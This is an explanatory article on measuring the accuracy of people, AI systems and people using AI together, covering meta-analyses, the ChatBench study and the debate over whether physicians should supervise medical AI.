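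People lowered their bids for a chance to use the AI less in response to errors than the odds seemed to justify. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten attempts and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, and people who had seen one error bid far less than 45 cents. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability. Anthis and colleagues also gave everyone a summary of the errors, which ordinary users don't get.

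### The cost of slowing people down

In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, says that people typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions. He thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept that effort. His claim is a market prediction rather than an experimental result, but it gives companies a reason not to ship forced pauses. A company that tests a forced pause will quickly see complaints and lost time in its data, but it won't see most of the errors that the pause helped users avoid.

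Companies can make friction optional, as OpenAI did in July 2025 with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which guides users through a problem instead of just giving the answer. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to turn friction on and off depending on the task. But people who choose such a mode may already be inclined to think things through, and those who rely on the AI too much may never turn it on.

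Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would take less of users' time, but the software would need to predict when the AI is wrong and the user is about to accept its answer. A model that gives high probabilities to its wrong answers, as ChatGPT-5 did on the law school questions, would often fail to trigger the pause when it was needed.

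## Comparing the accuracy of AI, people and people using AI

Whether a forced pause is worth the time it takes depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a design that suits one model may be a bad choice for a more accurate one.

### The better interface depends on the model

Take again the two hypothetical interfaces with agreement and recovery rates of 95% and 20% (the quick one) and 90% and 50% (the cautious one). The cautious interface gave better results with an AI that was right 80% of the time, but the ranking changes as the AI improves:

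| AI alone | With the quick interface | With the cautious interface |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 85.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 95% | 91.25% | 88% |

The cautious interface raises accuracy by 30 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. If q is the AI's accuracy, the two effects cancel out when 30 × (1 − q) = 5 × q, which gives q = 30/35, or about 85.7%.

Researchers often set the AI to make more mistakes than usual, because otherwise they would see few. It was right on 60% of the law school questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, and on 28 of the last 40 mammograms in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. At those levels of AI accuracy, the cautious interface leads to much more accurate answers. A company that adopted it for an AI that is right 95% of the time would lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy if the two rates stayed the same.

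At 95%, the AI alone also beats both interfaces. People improve on the AI only if they correct more of its mistakes than they reject of its right answers:

(1 − q) × recovery rate > q × (1 − agreement rate)

If users correct half of the wrong answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time, they will be more accurate than the AI as long as they reject less than 12.5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to reject less than about 2.6%.

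### What the scores take for granted

Claims that an AI is more accurate than people usually rest on two scores, one for the AI alone and one for people alone, both measured under conditions that researchers choose.

AI-alone scores usually come from tests in which someone has already collected the relevant facts and written them up well. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone in this way. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models were much worse at naming conditions when members of the public typed the prompts.

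A person-alone score may come from people working without their normal tools. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator on 56 difficult cases. The system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work from memory, without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A patient with a rare disease would want to know how the system compares with a doctor who can look things up and ask a specialist. Lifting the restrictions might not close the gap, though, since the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues had their usual references and still scored well below GPT-4.

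People's scores with AI can change even when the model and interface stay the same, as happened when Shaw and Nave added pay and feedback.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the paper converts each difference in performance to Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations.

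They asked whether people with AI did better than people alone, which they call augmentation, and better than both people alone and the AI alone, which they call synergy. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
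| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average people using AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The intervals overlap too much to show that this shortfall has grown. The baseline is also demanding, because it assumes that an organisation knows beforehand whether its staff or the AI will do better. When the two are close, the higher score is more likely to be due to luck.

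The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did worse on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and slightly better on creation tasks, such as writing or making images (+0.19). Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI.

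The strongest predictor was who did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). The researchers illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
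|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To reach 90% on the birds, people must have answered correctly on at least 63% of those the AI got wrong, even if they accepted all its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a better AI leads to worse teamwork mainly because its users are less able to judge it. But the inequality above also contributes, since a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more right answers that they can wrongly reject.

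In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. In the 2026 analysis, which includes more such studies, dividing the work was associated with more synergy (p = .031). People also improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work or offered explanations also differed from the rest in other ways.

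The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171, from 54 experiments, include results for the AI working alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show that AI helped people but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results are missing from the analysis.

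AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, so it can update itself. A model from another company rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. Its decisions matched the original ones for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in the extracted data. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake.

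Few of the older experiments gave people much chance to learn when to trust the AI. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions with feedback on whether people had been right, and none varied this feedback experimentally. Jones and colleagues later varied it and found that a chatbot's record affected students' willingness to follow it only if the students received feedback. The averages may therefore understate how well people could do with an AI once they had learned when to trust it.

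### The same questions with and without a user

Developers mostly publish scores for AI working alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how well such scores predict what people achieve with a model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark. Online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The workers earned 10 cents for each right answer and could write to the chatbot however they liked.

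The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. In the usual benchmark format, the model could reply only with the letter of its answer. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. In the other format, the model received the full question and could reply freely, as it would in a chat. The average difference was then 10 points.

GPT-4o's free-text accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first answered on their own. Benchmark scores alone would therefore have greatly overstated GPT-4o's advantage for users. Mozannar and colleagues similarly found that programmers' speed improved proportionally less than the models' coding scores.

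The free-text test also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, its correlation with the accuracy of people using the AI was about 0.45. The correlation would have been about 0.9 if users had performed just as the model did alone, even allowing for the small number of answers to each question.

Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user entering nearly the exact question, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. To see what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that a user got wrong with its help. Among those conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. So in most of them the user had no right answer to reject, often because the user had asked a related but vaguer question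 or left out a number.

Some users also reached the right answer on questions that a model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of those cases, the model itself gave the right answer, apparently helped by the user's wording or follow-up questions. When people first answered alone and then received AI support, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

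Testing every new model with hundreds of people is expensive, so the researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate users by training it on real conversations. On new questions, the simulator's results had a correlation with real users' accuracy of 0.63 when the model being tested was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama, up from about 0.4 without the training. The untrained simulator made too few of the mistakes people make, as did the simulated patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues. For Llama, the much cheaper free-text test did almost as well as the trained simulator, with a correlation of 0.61.

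### Judgement and deference

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 667 ChatBench participants. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, it estimates that using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and using Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call this improvement over people alone synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues would call it augmentation.

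Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%. But with the free-text test, Chang and colleagues found that people using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. Riedl and Weidmann's 71% probably comes from the single-letter format, which they use elsewhere to decide which questions a model could solve. If so, whether people improved on GPT-4o depends on whether the researchers let it write out its working.

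The same problem affects the finding that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone". A model that fails a mathematics question when it has to reply with one letter may solve it step by step in a chat, and the user can copy the result. A further analysis, based on the free-text scores, is more convincing. It covered questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone. On these, people with AI scored 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always used the answer of whichever of the two was more accurate on that question. So working together had a small benefit.

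For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied their methods to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In that experiment, 1,621 people either answered LSAT questions or judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and, in most cases, an explanation. The AI was a fixed classifier, so people could not discuss anything with it.

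| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Ideal choice between them | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |

The ideal row shows the accuracy of people who always took the AI's answer when it was right and otherwise gave the answer they would have given alone. The share of the possible gain is

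(people with AI − better of the two alone) / (ideal − better of the two alone)

For the LSAT, this is (69.3 − 65.0) / (85.5 − 65.0) = 21%. On all three tasks, people with AI were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone, but they achieved well under half of the gain they would have made by choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's.

All of the gain came from questions that the AI got right. On each of the 23 questions it got wrong, people did worse with the AI than without it. The published figures imply that on the seven LSAT questions the AI missed, people answered correctly about 59% of the time alone and 44% of the time with its advice. This comparison includes the unaided baseline that the mammography experiment lacked, and it shows that the wrong advice displaced right answers.

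Riedl and Weidmann treat the contrast with ChatBench as a sign that conversation works differently from fixed advice. The two datasets can't establish this, because they also differ in their AI systems, their tasks and what counts as the AI being wrong. When the AI was wrong in the 2021 experiment, everyone saw the wrong answer, while a chatbot that fails a question in a benchmark may still give a user the right answer. Shaw and Nave's participants did see a chatbot's wrong answers, and they were much less accurate on those puzzles than people without AI.

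Even the gain on the LSAT may not extend to other questions. The test had only 20 questions, and on a different 20 the AI might have missed ones that people also find hard. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the advantage over the better of the two was 4.2 points, with an interval from 2.1 points worse to 9.9 points better. The advantages on the two review tasks remained.

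The analysis also separates two ways in which people differ. Judgement is how often someone ends up right, counting cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice equally. Deference is how much better they do when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann measure both in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. Simplified to one person's agreement rate A and recovery rate R, the definitions are

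judgement = (log-odds of A + log-odds of R) / 2

deference = (log-odds of A − log-odds of R) / 2

A person with the quick interface's rates (95% and 20%) has a judgement of 0.78 and a deference of 2.17. A person with the cautious interface's rates (90% and 50%) has 1.10 for both. The first person has less judgement but still gets more answers right if the AI is accurate enough.

In the 2021 data, deference varied between people about half as much as judgement did on the book reviews, and nearly as much on the other two tasks. An employer who tested staff with a very accurate AI would therefore partly be selecting those who defer, and might rank them differently with an AI that made more mistakes. However, no one in that experiment answered both with and without AI, so someone who happened to get the same questions wrong as the AI would look deferential even if they ignored its advice.

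The ChatBench participants worked both alone and with AI, and those who did well alone were only somewhat more likely to do well with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. People whose messages took account of what the chatbot knew and needed did better with it, but not when working alone. A language model rated this quality from the messages, so the ratings may only measure how clear the prompts were. The average score of people working alone can't show who will be most accurate with AI.

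### When the agent decides whom to involve

With an agent, the model may decide whether a person contributes. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ability to do a task alone predicts how well it makes this choice. A model and a person each had a figure in a small maze, and either could reach the target. On every turn, the model chose whether to move its own figure or have the person move theirs. The person's figure started two steps closer to the target than the model's, two steps further away or at the same distance.

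When the models played alone, GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved all 50 mazes, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 49 and Command R solved 11. The three strong models almost always moved their own figure first when it was at least as close as the person's. When the person's figure was closer, they involved the person on 78% to 83% of first moves. Command R involved the person about 60% to 65% of the time, regardless of where the figures were.

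Solo ability predicted selective use of the person here, but only by separating the three models that passed from the one that failed. The three strong models performed about equally well on the solo test, so their results gave little indication of which would be the best partner. The four human players had co-written the paper and knew what it was about, and Li and colleagues present the results as descriptive.

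The experiment shows why the amount of human involvement is a poor measure of collaboration. Command R often requested help because it was bad at mazes, while the stronger models requested it when the person had a shorter route. Real work is harder to divide because nobody can count the steps in advance, so a model would have to estimate both its own chance of error and the person's.

### Should doctors supervise the AI?

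In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make the controversial claim that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. The claim covers five mental tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. According to Medical Economics, they expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

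The essay starts with studies in which AI already does better than physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians tested on a subset of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. Physicians who reviewed 159 simulated consultations preferred the way Google's AMIE system took a medical history. The essay then uses the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to argue that once AI is consistently better, a supervising doctor makes the results worse. It predicts that this will continue because experts tend to override algorithms and because doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skills.

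Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. The essay should still be judged on its merits, but their interest is a reason to check how the evidence was selected. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay cites the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4, also an older model, did much better alone than physicians using it. This is partly reasonable, since newer models should also beat doctors whom an old model beat, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. But that reasoning applies only to the AI's own score, and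 doesn't show that doctors would do as badly with a newer model or a better interface.

The accuracy lost by involving doctors has varied a great deal, even when the model was GPT-4 each time. Doctors using the open chatbot in that trial scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the gap was only 2 points in the trial by Everett and colleagues when clinicians saw the structured system's answer first. On decisions about how to manage a patient's care, a supplementary table to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) shows that physicians scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The physicians did not clearly beat the AI in any of these comparisons, which supports the essay. But a loss of 2 points or less, which could easily be due to chance, is a much weaker reason to remove the doctor than a loss of 16.

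The 2024 average is also limited as evidence about future care, because it mostly covers people who received a complete answer from an AI and decided whether to accept it. A doctor could instead examine the patient while the AI chose the tests, or review only the cases on which the AI was unsure. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

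Robert Wachter, a physician and author, accepts that AI will often do better with a "curated set of facts" and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that patients can supply those facts, and cites the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues. He also thinks the essay neglects much of what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the trial "just a bad study" in a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argue that its participants had to pass on someone else's symptoms, whereas a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so.

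Emanuel and Baker-Butler are right that participants were playing patients, although real patients also leave out details they don't know are important. A better explanation for the disagreement is that the two sides have different interfaces in mind. The Oxford study by Bean and colleagues tested plain chat windows that mostly let the user lead. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite AMIE, which interviews people, and a study of 461 real visits in which an AI held a structured chat with each patient. Breda and colleagues found that interviewing improved the list of possible conditions even when the underlying model stayed the same. The Oxford result may therefore be a good reason to distrust open chatbots but not AI built to take a medical history.

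In the study of real visits, the AI recommended better treatments than physicians who had access to its recommendations. The objection about curated facts doesn't apply to this study, which is probably the strongest evidence in the reply. But if many physicians never looked at the recommendations, the study is closer to a comparison of AI with physicians alone than with physicians who used AI.

Another objection is that the scores may measure the wrong thing. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points out that hospitals have long known that improving a measurable process does not always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The system supported clinicians, so the trial did not directly test AI working alone, but it does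 show that better written answers may not lead to healthier patients.

The essay cites some evidence from real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes whose insulin was adjusted by a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of that advantage may come from the AI being available between appointments rather than from better decisions. Patients benefit equally either way, but the trial is weak evidence on whether AI would make better diagnoses in an emergency department.

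The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" currently, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. His question is a fair one about trust and physical care, but the answer doesn't show which diagnosis would be more accurate. Prasad, another physician, finds the essay's prediction plausible and suggests that a nurse could provide much of the human contact that patients need.

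### What a fair comparison has to report

A hospital deciding between doctors, an AI and doctors with an AI needs results for all three on the same cases. For the AI alone, a study should report the exact model, the full prompt and who wrote the input. If patients will write the input in practice, they should also write it in the test. For people alone, the study should report how much time they had and which tools and colleagues they could consult, and these conditions should match their normal work.

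A study of people using AI should describe the interface in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it, including when the advice appeared, whether it came with sources or an explanation, and whether the AI could see the user's own answer. It should also describe the training, pay and feedback that participants received.

Studies should report overall accuracy together with the agreement and recovery rates, and with the accuracy of unaided people both on the cases the AI got right and on those it got wrong. The unaided figures help show whether wrong advice caused people's errors or they would have made them anyway. The two rates also let readers estimate what would happen with a different model. In the LSAT experiment from 2021, the rates work out at about 83% and 44%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same rates would give 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 44% = 79%, so people using the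 AI would go from being 4 points more accurate than it to 11 points less accurate. Only a new test with the better AI could show whether the rates would stay the same.

The uncertainty in an accuracy estimate should reflect the choice of cases as well as the choice of people. If a thousand participants all answer the same 20 questions, their answers give a precise estimate of accuracy on those questions but much less information about accuracy on others.

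Finally, a study should report which mistakes each option makes and how much harm they do. An AI that is right 90% of the time but sends people with heart attacks home is worse than a doctor who is right 88% of the time and whose mistakes are mostly unnecessary blood tests.
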